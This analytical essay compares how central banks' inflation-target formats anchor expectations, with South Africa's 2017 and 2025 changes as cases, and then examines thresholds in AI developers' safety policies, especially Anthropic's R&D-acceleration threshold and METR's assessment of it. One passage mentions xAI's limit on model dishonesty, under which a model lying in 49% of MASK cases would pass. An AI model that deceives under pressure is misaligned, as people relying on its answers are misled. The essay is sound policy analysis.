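Ehrmann's test and Grosse-Steffen's would rank the countries differently, even though both calculations are correct. The range country would come first on Ehrmann's test because its pass-through is 0.2, compared with 0.45 for the point country. It would come last on Grosse-Steffen's because none of its six-year forecasts are within 0.1 points of 2%, while all of the point country's are.

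A central bank that is content with any rate from 1 to 3% could be satisfied with the range country's forecasts, at least those for six years ahead, but one that wanted people to expect 2% could not. The gap is larger in this example than in Grosse-Steffen's data, where it was about half a point.

The two studies also differ in forecast horizon. Forecasts for next year depend on how quickly people expect the central bank to bring inflation back to target, while six-year forecasts depend on the level they expect it to reach. Ehrmann chose short horizons because the flexibility hypothesis is mostly about the path of inflation, and he expected the target's format to matter less in the long run. Grosse-Steffen's results suggest that it matters in the long run too.

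Grosse-Steffen attributes the disagreement to differences in horizon, sample and test, and calls the two sets of findings complementary. In a June 2021 draft, Grosse-Steffen had gone further and argued that pass-through is less suitable for comparing formats because it ignores the level of expectations. The Banque de France blog post makes a similar point about Ehrmann's results, but it is headed with the claim that a range reduces anchoring. This is true if anchoring is measured by distance from the midpoint, but not if it is measured by pass-through. The post is also intended to support the ECB's choice of a 2% point target.

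### Countries choose their own formats

Countries that adopted ranges may have differed from the rest before they had any target. We can check this because Ehrmann also estimated pass-through for the years before each country adopted inflation targeting, grouping countries by the first format they later chose. The table shows pass-through to next year's forecast.

| Economies and format | Before targeting | Under the target | Change |
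|---|---|---|---|
| All, point | 0.695 | 0.449 | −0.246 |
| All, tolerance band | 0.623 | 0.406 | −0.217 |
| All, range | 0.434 | 0.220 | −0.214 |
| Advanced, point | 0.546 | 0.317 | −0.229 |
| Advanced, tolerance band | 0.435 | 0.356 | −0.079 |
| Advanced, range | 0.774 | 0.217 | −0.557 |
| Emerging, point | 0.826 | 0.286 | −0.540 |
| Emerging, tolerance band | 0.523 | 0.371 | −0.152 |
| Emerging, range | 0.404 | 0.200 | −0.204 |

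In the full sample, pass-through fell by nearly the same amount under all three formats. Before any country had a target, pass-through was already 0.26 lower in the countries that later adopted ranges than in those that later adopted points. The gap was 0.23 after they adopted targets. On this evidence, ranges did not cause the difference.

Evidence from the advanced economies gives more support to ranges. The countries that later adopted ranges started with the highest pass-through and ended with the lowest, which Ehrmann rightly calls remarkable. But in the emerging economies, point targets brought the largest improvement. The figures for the years before targeting also rest on only 34 observations, and only four advanced economies began with a range: Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic and New Zealand.

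Grosse-Steffen deals with the problem by comparing each country with itself over time. This removes the effect of any permanent difference between countries, such as a tradition of sound institutions. It doesn't account for why a country changed format when it did. A central bank may name a midpoint just when inflation has settled there, in which case forecasts would have moved closer to the midpoint anyway.

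The method also relies on the few countries that changed format. By Grosse-Steffen's classification, at most five moved between a pure range and another numerical format during his sample period: Colombia, the Czech Republic, New Zealand, South Korea and Thailand. Australia, Israel and South Africa kept their ranges throughout, so they provide almost no evidence of what a different format would have done there.

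Only South Korea moved directly from a pure range to a pure point. The rest of the evidence comparing points with ranges is indirect. Some countries moved from a range to a hybrid, others moved between a hybrid and a point, and the regression adds the effects of the two steps. The estimated 22-percentage-point advantage of point targets over ranges therefore assumes that moving from a hybrid to a point would have had the same effect in countries that only moved from a range to a hybrid.

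Grosse-Steffen also reports that a numerical target does not in itself improve anchoring compared with a looser definition of price stability. The evidence for this is even narrower. Only the United States and Japan switched from a looser definition to a numerical target in his sample, both in 2012, and Japan had one of the two weakest inflation records among the 29 countries. When he excluded Japan and Turkey, numerical targets did improve anchoring two years ahead, though not at longer horizons.

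### What counts as a range

The two studies classify Canada's target differently, as they do New Zealand's since 2012. Ehrmann counts Canada's target as a range, while Grosse-Steffen counts it as a point with a tolerance band.

These decisions affect a large part of the evidence. Ehrmann's list of targets contains 1,486 months of target ranges before he drops the unsettled periods. Canada accounts for 350 of them, and New Zealand since 2012 for almost 100. Nearly a third of his range months therefore come from central banks that, on Grosse-Steffen's classification, had given forecasters a reference value. Some of the success that Ehrmann credits to ranges may be due to hybrids, which would reduce the disagreement between the two studies.

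Point targets have a similar problem, although Ehrmann considers them easier to classify. The United Kingdom accounts for 326 of the 891 months of point targets in his sample of advanced economies. Forecasters there also know of an interval around the target, because the Bank of England must write an open letter when inflation is more than 1 percentage point above or below it.

### The inflation surge of 2021 to 2023

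Ehrmann's data end in February 2020 and Grosse-Steffen's in the second quarter of that year, so neither study can show whether its ranking held through the inflation surge that followed. Grosse-Steffen's seminar abstract from June 2024 still described the same 29-country panel and finding on numerical targets.

The earlier results are a poor guide to the inflation surge because in most of the long misses in advanced economies before 2020, inflation was below target. On Grosse-Steffen's index of persistent misses, the worst overshoot in any advanced economy scored 2.54, equivalent to five years with inflation about 1.6 points above target. An economy with inflation 5 points above target for two years and on target for the other three would score 10.

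A surge of that size also makes the formats harder to tell apart. When inflation is 8%, a central bank with a 2% target has missed by 6 points, and one with a range of 1 to 3% has missed by 5. Forecasters in both countries may pay more attention to how quickly their central bank raises interest rates than to how it worded its target.

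## Countries that changed the format of their target

When a country changed the format of its target, it may also have lowered the target, pursued it more strictly, or had a good harvest. A regression across countries shows little of this, which is easier to see in individual cases.

South Africa is the most useful case because its inflation target has had three formats. From 2000 the target was a range of 3 to 6%. In 2017 the South African Reserve Bank kept the range but began to aim explicitly at the 4.5% midpoint. In November 2025 the government and the bank replaced the range with a 3% point target and a tolerance band of 1 percentage point either side. Every quarter, South Africa's Bureau for Economic Research asks financial analysts, businesses and trade unions what inflation they expect. Unless a group is named, the expectations below are the average for all three.

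### Expectations at the top of a range

Janse van Rensburg, Rakgalakane and colleagues (2026) calculate in the Reserve Bank's *Occasional Bulletin of Economic Notes* that inflation averaged 6.2% from 2000 to mid-2017, slightly above the range. Expectations for two years ahead had also settled near 6%. The bank had not named a preferred rate within the range. But according to Foresto, Reid and colleagues (2026) in *The role of inflation expectations in the path to 3%*, its interest-rate decisions implied an aim of just under 6%, which it acknowledged in October 2017. The bank's governor, Kganyago (2026), recalls in *Overview of the South African economy* that it often tolerated inflation of 6% in that decade.

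These expectations were steady, and Foresto and colleagues find that they hardly reacted to the latest inflation figures. They were also 1.5 percentage points above the midpoint, which a test of pass-through would not have detected. The respondents had not misjudged the bank, because the range let it aim near the upper edge without announcing this, and people inferred its aim from its conduct. Beechey and Österholm modelled much the same possibility.

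### Naming the midpoint in 2017

In July 2017 the bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, said that it would prefer inflation of 4.5%. Foresto and colleagues, most of them on the bank's staff, estimated how fast expectations followed. Leaving out a constant, their equation is

change in gap = −s · (last quarter's gap) + c · (change in inflation)

where the gap is expected inflation minus 4.5%, s is the share of the gap that respondents close each quarter, and c is their reaction to new inflation figures. For the median firm, s was 0.36. If inflation is steady, a firm that starts at 6% will expect about 5.5% after one quarter, 4.75% after four and 4.57% after seven.

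On this calculation, firms needed seven quarters to close 95% of the gap, financial analysts four, and trade unions two. The paper's introduction describes the same figures as the time to 90% convergence, but the estimate for firms fits 95%. The result for unions comes from only 10 to 15 respondents a quarter, and Foresto and colleagues warn that the estimates for firms are sensitive to outliers and to the choice of dates.

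Before the announcement, the median firm closed 81% of any gap between its inflation expectation and 6% each quarter, so firms returned to the old rate much faster than they later moved to the new one. After the announcement, they also began to react to the latest inflation figures. Foresto and colleagues conclude that firms needed to see low inflation as well as hear the announcement. Analysts adjusted their expectations faster than before and paid little attention to new inflation figures, which is better evidence that the announcement itself influenced them.

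The bank was also lucky. Food prices were rising more slowly as the effects of a drought faded, oil was cheap, and the rand had stabilised. The state electricity company raised its prices by 2.1% in 2017, after average increases of 14.8% a year over the previous decade. Expectations would probably have fallen somewhat even if the bank had said nothing.

The midpoint also failed to anchor expectations during the next large shock, the inflation that followed the pandemic. Expectations for the next five years peaked at 5.5% at the end of 2022, one percentage point above the midpoint.

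### A new format and a lower target in 2025

The South African Reserve Bank started aiming at 3% before its official target changed. Kganyago said in May 2025 that he preferred 3%, and in July that the bank would base its forecasts on that rate. For more than three months, the bank was aiming at the lower edge of the official range, which was still 3 to 6%. The finance minister announced the new target on 12 November. National Treasury's *Treasury and South African Reserve Bank announce new inflation target* allowed two years for implementation and explained the band around 3% as room for unexpected shocks.

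Eight days later, in the South African Reserve Bank's *Statement of the Monetary Policy Committee* (2025), Kganyago explained that the bank was not indifferent to where inflation fell within the 2–4% band. "We want to be at 3%," he said. He expected inflation to stay inside the band most of the time and to leave it only after severe shocks. In Chung and colleagues' terms, he was describing an uncertainty range, not an indifference range. His test for the new target was whether longer-run expectations would settle at 3% and stay there despite shocks.

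In the first survey after the change, two-year-ahead expectations fell from 4.2% to 3.7%, according to Engineering News' *South African inflation expectations fall toward 3% target* (2025). Five-year expectations fell by the same amount.

Many firms had heard the news. A few days after the announcement, the survey asked firms what level of inflation the Reserve Bank preferred. Monique Reid and two colleagues at the bank report in another *Occasional Bulletin* note that, of the 125 firms that answered, 48% said 3% and another 38% gave a number between 3 and 4.5%. Half of this second group said 3.5%, close to the latest inflation rate of 3.6%, so they may have been reporting recent experience. Only five firms gave a range, but the question asked for a level, so this is weak evidence of whether firms had noticed the band.

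During 2025 the median two-year-ahead forecast fell by 1.3 points among firms that correctly named 3% as the target, and by about 0.8 points among those that gave a number between 3 and 4.5%. Even firms that didn't know the target could see that inflation averaged only 3.2% that year.

The 2025 change does not isolate the effect of replacing a range with a point, because the bank also lowered the centre of its target from 4.5% to 3% and narrowed the interval at the same time. People who trusted the bank would have lowered their forecasts just as much if it had announced a range of 2 to 4%.

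The 2017 change is more informative because the official range stayed the same. Expectations near 6% and near 4.5% were both compatible with that range, so the range alone had not determined where expectations settled. They moved when the bank named a number inside the range and set interest rates to match. The bank also lowered its actual aim at the same time, so the episode does not show how much of the effect came from the announcement and how much from the policy. A bank that had always aimed at 4.5% and only later announced it would have provided a cleaner test.

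### The oil shock of 2026

War broke out in Iran on 28 February 2026, and restrictions on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz pushed up the price of oil. South African inflation rose from about 3% before the war to 4.5% in May and 5% in June. The shock came three and a half months after the new target, when expectations were still falling.

Respondents answered the first-quarter survey between 16 February and 5 March, too early for their answers to reflect most of the shock. Their five-year expectations fell to a record low of 3.6%, according to Business Day's *Inflation expectations tick up among SA households* (2026). Three months later, their forecasts had risen for every year, according to Bizcommunity's *South African inflation expectations jump in second quarter on oil price shock* (2026). The table gives average expected inflation in each survey.

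| Survey | For 2026 (%) | For 2027 (%) | For 2028 (%) | Next five years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 3.8 | 3.7 | – | 3.7 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

In the second quarter, expectations for 2028 rose by 0.3 points while inflation rose by 1 to 1.5 points, depending on whether respondents had seen the May figure. That is a pass-through of 0.2 to 0.3, so respondents evidently expected most of the shock to fade.

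Five-year expectations are less reassuring. The five-year average rose by 0.5 points, and counting from 2026, the increases for the first three years account for only about 0.3 points of that. Respondents therefore seem to have raised their forecasts for later years too, unless they answered the five-year question less carefully.

When the South African Reserve Bank raised its interest rate from 6.75% to 7% in May 2026, its main model projected two-year-ahead inflation expectations of 3.3% for the second quarter, according to that month's statement. The survey result was 3.9%. In July the bank called this an upside surprise and modelled what would happen if expectations kept rising.

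Inflation expectations stopped rising in the third quarter, as the table shows and as Business Day's *Inflation expectations ease despite continued Middle East tensions* (2026) reported. Two-year-ahead and five-year expectations had both fallen by 0.6 points from the survey just before the new target. Two-year-ahead expectations had then regained a third of that fall, and five-year expectations had regained two thirds.

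The average combines groups with different expectations. For 2028, analysts expected 3.4% and trade unions 3.9%, according to The Citizen's *US Fed increases interest rates* (2026), which implies roughly 4.1% for businesses. Unions had reacted most strongly to the shock, raising their forecast for 2028 from 3.7% to 4.4% before lowering it again. Households, which the average excludes, expected 8.3% a year over the next five years. No change of format since 2000 appears to have brought their long-run expectations close to the target.

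Breakeven rates, which compare the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked bonds, indicate the inflation that investors want to be compensated for. The five-year and ten-year rates rose from below 4% before the war to about 4.4% and 4.6% in May. In July, Kganyago said that long-term bond yields were close to their pre-war level, which he took as a sign that investors thought the shock was temporary. But those yields also depend on real interest rates, so breakeven rates are the more direct measure, and in July they were still higher than at the start of the year.

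Expectations did not hold at 3% by Kganyago's own test, because they had never reached it. The average expectation of 3.8% for 2028 is inside the band but close to its upper edge, and expectations had also settled near the top of the old range. It is too early to say that they are settling near the top again, because they had been falling from well above 4% until the war began.

The third-quarter survey also came before another rise in inflation, to 5.2% in October. In November the bank left its rate at 7.25%, although three of the seven committee members wanted an increase. Kganyago said inflation would probably stay above 5% into early 2027, as quoted in SAnews' *Interest rate stays unchanged at 7.25%* (2026). He also repeated the commitment to return inflation to 3%, according to Mail & Guardian's *Reserve Bank holds rates at 7.25% as MPC split over possible hike* (2026).

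### The bank's stress test

Janse van Rensburg and two colleagues at the Reserve Bank estimated that, under a 3% target, inflation would have a 78% chance of staying between 2 and 4% without major shocks and a 62% chance when several shocks combine. Their note dates from September 2025, before the official change and the war, though the bank published it a year later. Two of the three had also helped to write the bank's paper in favour of a lower target, so their estimate was not an independent test.

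To get the 78%, Janse van Rensburg and colleagues assume that the standard deviation of inflation will fall in proportion to its average. From mid-2017 to mid-2025, inflation averaged 4.7% with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so at 3% inflation the standard deviation would be 0.8 to 0.9 points. If the standard deviation instead stays at 1.3 points and inflation is normally distributed around 3%, the chance of staying inside the band is 56%.

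The 62% figure is based on inflation six quarters ahead in 100,000 simulations of the bank's model, run with random combinations of 43 kinds of shock. This figure is more informative because several shocks often arrive together. It still depends on the model's assumption that people's expectations react only mildly.

They also estimated that oil would have to rise by about 46% to keep inflation more than 1 point above target for a full year. In January 2026 the South African Reserve Bank assumed an oil price of $65 a barrel, and its July estimate for the second quarter was $96.60, an increase of 49%. Leaving the band after such a shock is consistent with the stress test, but it shows that outsiders can learn little from the 78% about a year with a war in it.

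Janse van Rensburg and colleagues thought an explicit point target without a band would be better for managing expectations. Their employer later adopted a different format.

### Other central banks that changed format

Elsewhere, too, other things changed at about the same time as the format.

| Central bank | Change of format | Level of the aim | Policy and circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2012 | Range of 1–3%, then the same range with a focus on 2% | Unchanged | New governor; inflation near 1% |
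| Sweden, 2010 | 2% with a band, then 2% alone | Unchanged | Interest rates rose, then fell below zero; inflation near zero by 2014 |
| Sweden, 2017 | 2% alone, then 2% with a band | Unchanged, but for a different price index | Inflation back near 2% |
| Euro area, 2021 | "Below, but close to, 2%", then 2% | Up by perhaps 0.1–0.2 points | Inflation surge within months |
| United States, 2012 | No official target, then 2% | Little changed | Interest rates near zero; fairly stable inflation |
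| Japan, 2012–13 | Definition of price stability, then a 1% goal, then a 2% target | From about 1% to 2% | Large bond purchases after years of falling prices |

New Zealand's change most resembles South Africa's in 2017, because both central banks stressed the midpoint of an unchanged range. Professional forecasters' long-run expectations for New Zealand were later very close to the midpoint, but inflation stayed below 2% for most of the four years after the change, which gave them a reason to lower their forecasts anyway. The managers whom Kumar and colleagues surveyed seem not to have noticed the change, since few of them had heard of the target.

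Sweden comes closest to a test of the band by itself, because the Riksbank kept its 2% point target throughout. After it dropped the band in 2010, five-year expectations at first stayed near 2%, then slipped below it in 2014 and 2015. The missing band is an unlikely cause, since inflation had fallen almost to zero after the Riksbank raised interest rates in 2010 and 2011, partly out of concern about household debt. Expectations recovered to near 2% after the Riksbank cut rates below zero and inflation picked up. This happened before the band returned in September 2017, so its return cannot explain the recovery either.

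After the new band was introduced, Swedish inflation rose to about 10% in late 2022, far outside the band, but five-year expectations among financial-market participants stayed fairly close to 2%. The Riksbank was raising interest rates quickly by then, which probably reassured people more than the band did.

In the euro area, professional forecasters' long-term expectations rose from a little under 2% in mid-2021 to about 2% in early 2022, as they would if forecasters believed the new target. But inflation rose from about 2% to 5% over the same period, which could also have raised their expectations. An experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues held current inflation constant and found that the new number alone had no detectable effect on German households' expectations. Professionals follow the central bank more closely, so they may still have reacted to it.

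Brent Bundick and Lee Smith, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, used bond prices to study whether surprises in new American and Japanese inflation figures changed the compensation investors demand for inflation many years away. In the United States, this compensation stopped reacting after the Federal Reserve adopted its 2% target. In Japan, long-horizon bond-market measures continued to react after the Bank of Japan adopted a numerical target.

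This is a test of pass-through, so it does not show that American investors expected 2%. The two countries also differed in more than format. American inflation had been fairly close to 2% for years, and Federal Reserve officials had already published long-run projections just below that rate, so the new target largely matched what investors had seen. The Bank of Japan was asking people to expect a rate of inflation that the country had not sustained for two decades.

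## The numbers in AI developers' safety policies

The central banks that changed format all targeted a rate of inflation, which statisticians publish every month. AI developers have no common unit like this. Most of their thresholds describe in words what a model can do. A few contain numbers, but these may refer to quantities as different as the speed of research, the share of questions a model answers, and deaths.

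The table gives lines from five developers' policies. Anthropic's lines come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The others come from the versions that METR compared in December 2025. Developers revise these documents often, so some of those lines may have changed since.

| Developer and version | Line | Kind of line | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
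| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Verbal capability threshold | Anthropic maintains or improves its existing safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | "Double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities | Numeric capability threshold | Security projects, logging of all critical AI development, risk reports with outside review |
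| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known biological or chemical threats (High) | Verbal capability threshold | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | A new model generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" (Critical) | Numeric capability threshold | Safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Help for low- to medium-resourced actors that adds "expected harm at severe scale" | Verbal, in terms of risk | Safeguards, or a halt if they are inadequate |
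| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Verbal, in terms of risk | Meta stops development if it cannot mitigate the risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answers to "less than 1 out of 20" restricted queries | Benchmark cut-off | xAI may deploy the model only below this rate |

AI developers use the word "threshold" for very different obligations. Reaching Meta's threshold can stop development. Reaching Anthropic's doubling threshold mainly commits the company to projects and reports. Anthropic lists stricter measures only as recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following them alone. It promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. For a company in a close race, the doubling threshold is therefore more like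 the Bank of England's duty to write an open letter than a requirement to slow development.

### What the words leave open

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" do not correspond to any particular test result, so a developer has to decide which tests to use and what score counts as reaching the threshold. It usually makes those decisions after publishing the policy.

A threshold stated in words can still be precise about what it compares. OpenAI compares a novice using its model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace a scarce specialist whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, where "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

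A fixed baseline matters because small increases add up. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task without AI, and each of five successive models adds 4 percentage points. The fifth model adds 20 points compared with no AI, but only 4 compared with its predecessor. A developer that always used the previous model as its baseline might never reach a threshold of 10 points.

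Meta's use of the word "uniquely" could create a moving baseline of this kind. If another company's model already enables a scenario, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely, even though it makes the same attack possible.

Some policies also specify how much harm they are meant to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic compares the worst biological weapons to COVID-19. It declines to adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk in general, though California law has one with much lower figures than OpenAI's. These numbers determine which dangers a policy covers, but outsiders cannot learn from them how likely such a disaster has to be before the developer acts. A company could tolerate a one-in-a-million chance or a one-in-ten chance under the same definition.

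### Exact limits with room inside them

xAI's limit of 1 in 20 looks like the easiest line in the table to check. It applies to the model's behaviour after safeguards, since a model may know how to make a weapon and still refuse to explain it. But the result depends on which questions xAI puts in the test and what it counts as an answer. It also depends on how persistent users are. If a model answers 5% of restricted queries and each rephrasing is an independent attempt, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

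xAI's second limit shows that a number can be exact and undemanding at once. It requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. A model that lies in 49% of the cases would pass. In the passage that METR quotes, xAI also describes its thresholds as ones it "may utilize", which is weaker than a promise to use them.

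OpenAI's one-fifth is similarly precise in some ways and loose in others. The company's example is a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, that takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace has to last for several months. But model generations differ in size, and OpenAI decides what counts as one. A second definition of the same level, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", contains no number, so OpenAI could declare the level reached without measuring development time.

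OpenAI's threshold for automated research is much higher than Anthropic's. OpenAI's requires making the same progress in a fifth of the time, a fivefold speedup, while Anthropic's requires a twofold speedup. If both companies were advancing at three times their old rate, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold and OpenAI would still be well short of its own. An outsider who read only that one company had crossed its threshold could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

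### What Anthropic's doubling measures

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if the company observes or expects a "dramatic acceleration", meaning a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve. For the second case, automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

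A threshold of "double" the normal rate needs a unit. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9×. Double that rate means two normal years of growth in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81×. Someone who read it as 18× would set the threshold far too low, because a gain of 18× in a year is only about 1.3 times the normal rate (log 18 divided by log 9).

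The threshold also has to specify what is doubling. An earlier version referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that this could mean doubling either the rate at which capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and chose the first. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. The polls are loose evidence, but on the second reading they would put Anthropic far above the threshold.

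METR's estimate comes from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it 11 weeks of access to internal data. METR mainly used an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

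The assumption that all points are equally hard to gain matters because an index point does not represent a fixed amount of progress. Suppose a developer's score rises by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next. If the assumption holds, progress was 1.9 times as fast in the second year. If the later points were a third easier to gain, those 19 points equal about 12.7 of the earlier ones, and progress was only about 1.3 times as fast.

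The index also mainly covers tasks with clear instructions and results that can be graded, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to aggregate capabilities. Progress on open-ended research, such as deciding which experiment to run, may be slower.

### Two baselines

Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended pace it has observed without such help. The current pace has to be double both. The table shows how those two paces can differ, assuming the fastest past pace was 10 index points a year.

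| Case | Pace without AI now | Actual pace | Compared with no AI | Compared with fastest past pace | Double both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 5 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | No |
| AI causes all of the speed-up | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Other factors contribute too | 12 | 20 | 1.7 | 2.0 | No |
| METR's central estimates | 11.8 | 19 | 1.6 | 1.9 | No |

Anthropic addressed the first case in July 2026, stating that the threshold would not be met if AI only kept progress steady while other sources of progress ran out, because there would be little reason to expect further acceleration.

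The last row combines METR's factor of 1.9 with its rough judgement that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. AI then accounts for 7.2 of the 9 extra points, and the pace without it would be 11.8. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the measured pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate before it was double the pace without AI. This reading is strict and perhaps not the one Anthropic intends, because if all of the doubling had to come from AI, the policy would not need a separate condition that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it.

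The 80% figure is hard to check. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

METR's comparison also runs from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not be Anthropic's fastest earlier period. Brinsa reports that a slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger. If the fastest earlier pace was 12 points a year rather than 10, an actual pace of 19 is only 1.6 times as fast.

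### How long, and who decides

Anthropic requires the earlier "extended progress" to span at least three model generations, so that one lucky release does not set the baseline. It sets no minimum for the faster pace, and it does not define a generation. Three of the unreleased models that METR examined finished training between July and October 2026. If each counts as a generation, three generations can pass in about three months.

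Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold. For its February 2026 risk report, it relied partly on a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended a larger sample, finer response options and more leading indicators of progress.

By August, Anthropic had such indicators, and they suggested an acceleration close to the threshold. The public version of its next risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the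 models of mid-July were low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

People with much the same evidence drew different conclusions. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who concluded after METR published its estimate for October that it looked as if the threshold had been crossed.

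On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a share-offering document that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

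The word "expect" in the policy allows for this, with good reason. Benchmarks show a faster pace only after the research behind it is done, so a developer that waited for proof would act late. But outsiders cannot check an expectation. Zinner points out that the document does not identify the future models, the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or the date. Central banks also act on forecasts, but outsiders can eventually check those against a number that someone else publishes.

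Anthropic's threshold is also harder to check than an inflation target. Sampling error in consumer prices can blur the difference between 2.0% and 2.2%, but not between 2% and 4%. After 11 weeks inside the company, METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. For now, the measurement is a wide range, and Anthropic's single-number threshold falls somewhere in the middle of it.

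### Why few policies state a probability

A risk threshold would avoid some of these difficulties by limiting the risk of harm itself, which is what people care about. For instance, a developer could promise that its model will add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands.

To apply this limit, the developer would have to estimate how many groups attempt such an attack and how much the model improves their chances. Suppose ten groups try each year, and the model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The added risk is about 0.2 percentage points a year, twice the limit. With two groups it would be 0.04 points, well within the limit, and with fifty it would be about 1 point, ten times the limit. The developer can use laboratory tests to learn something about the model's effect on a group's chances, but not to estimate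 the number of groups.

Developers have no accident records to fill that gap, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether risk thresholds have been passed. A less technical obstacle is probably that publishing a tolerable probability of mass death invites headlines and lawsuits in a way that promising to prevent "severe" harm does not.

The best-known case for setting risk thresholds is *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024). They argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because a capability matters only through the harm it makes likely, but are harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those when making decisions.

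In the example with ten groups, a limit of 0.1 percentage points means that the model may raise each group's chance of success to at most 2 in 10,000. This gives the people who design the laboratory tests a target. It also shows outsiders which figures are matters of judgement, so a critic who believes that fifty groups would try can dispute the estimate of ten. A limit expressed only as "significantly" contains no estimate to dispute.

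SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, gives two further arguments for stating an accepted level of risk. Every developer already accepts some level through its choice of safeguards, and leaving it unstated makes it harder for others to question. Stating it also makes any later weakening visible. In SaferAI's scheme, the developer would break its risk tolerance down into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for danger and one for safeguards. For example, if a model scores above a given level on a biology test, its safeguards must block a given share of misuse attempts. If they cannot, the developer stops development or deployment.

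The Frontier Model Forum prefers capabilities as the working measure because developers can test them before release. This is a strong practical argument, and Koessler and colleagues largely accept it. The two sides disagree more about whether developers should disclose the level of risk behind a decision than about what should trigger the decision.

Developers that use capability thresholds cannot entirely avoid that question. A developer that sets its threshold at "significant" help must have some idea of how much help would be too much, even if it has never written down a number. Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" has the form of a risk calculation, since expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, but the company gives neither figure in its definition.

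Only a risk threshold takes safeguards into account. A model that could help a novice build a weapon crosses a capability threshold however good its safeguards are. Under a risk threshold, safeguards that stop nine out of ten attempts would reduce the added risk in the example from 0.2 to 0.02 percentage points, and the developer could release the model. This gives the developer a reason to build effective safeguards, but also a reason to overestimate how well they work.

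### An assessment of twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used SaferAI's scheme to score twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave reasons for each company's score on every criterion. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

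They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 75% for having a risk officer and 0% for internal audits, while another scores 0% for the officer and 50% for the audits. With equal weights, they average 37.5% and 25%, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would average 62.5%.

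| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every leading practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

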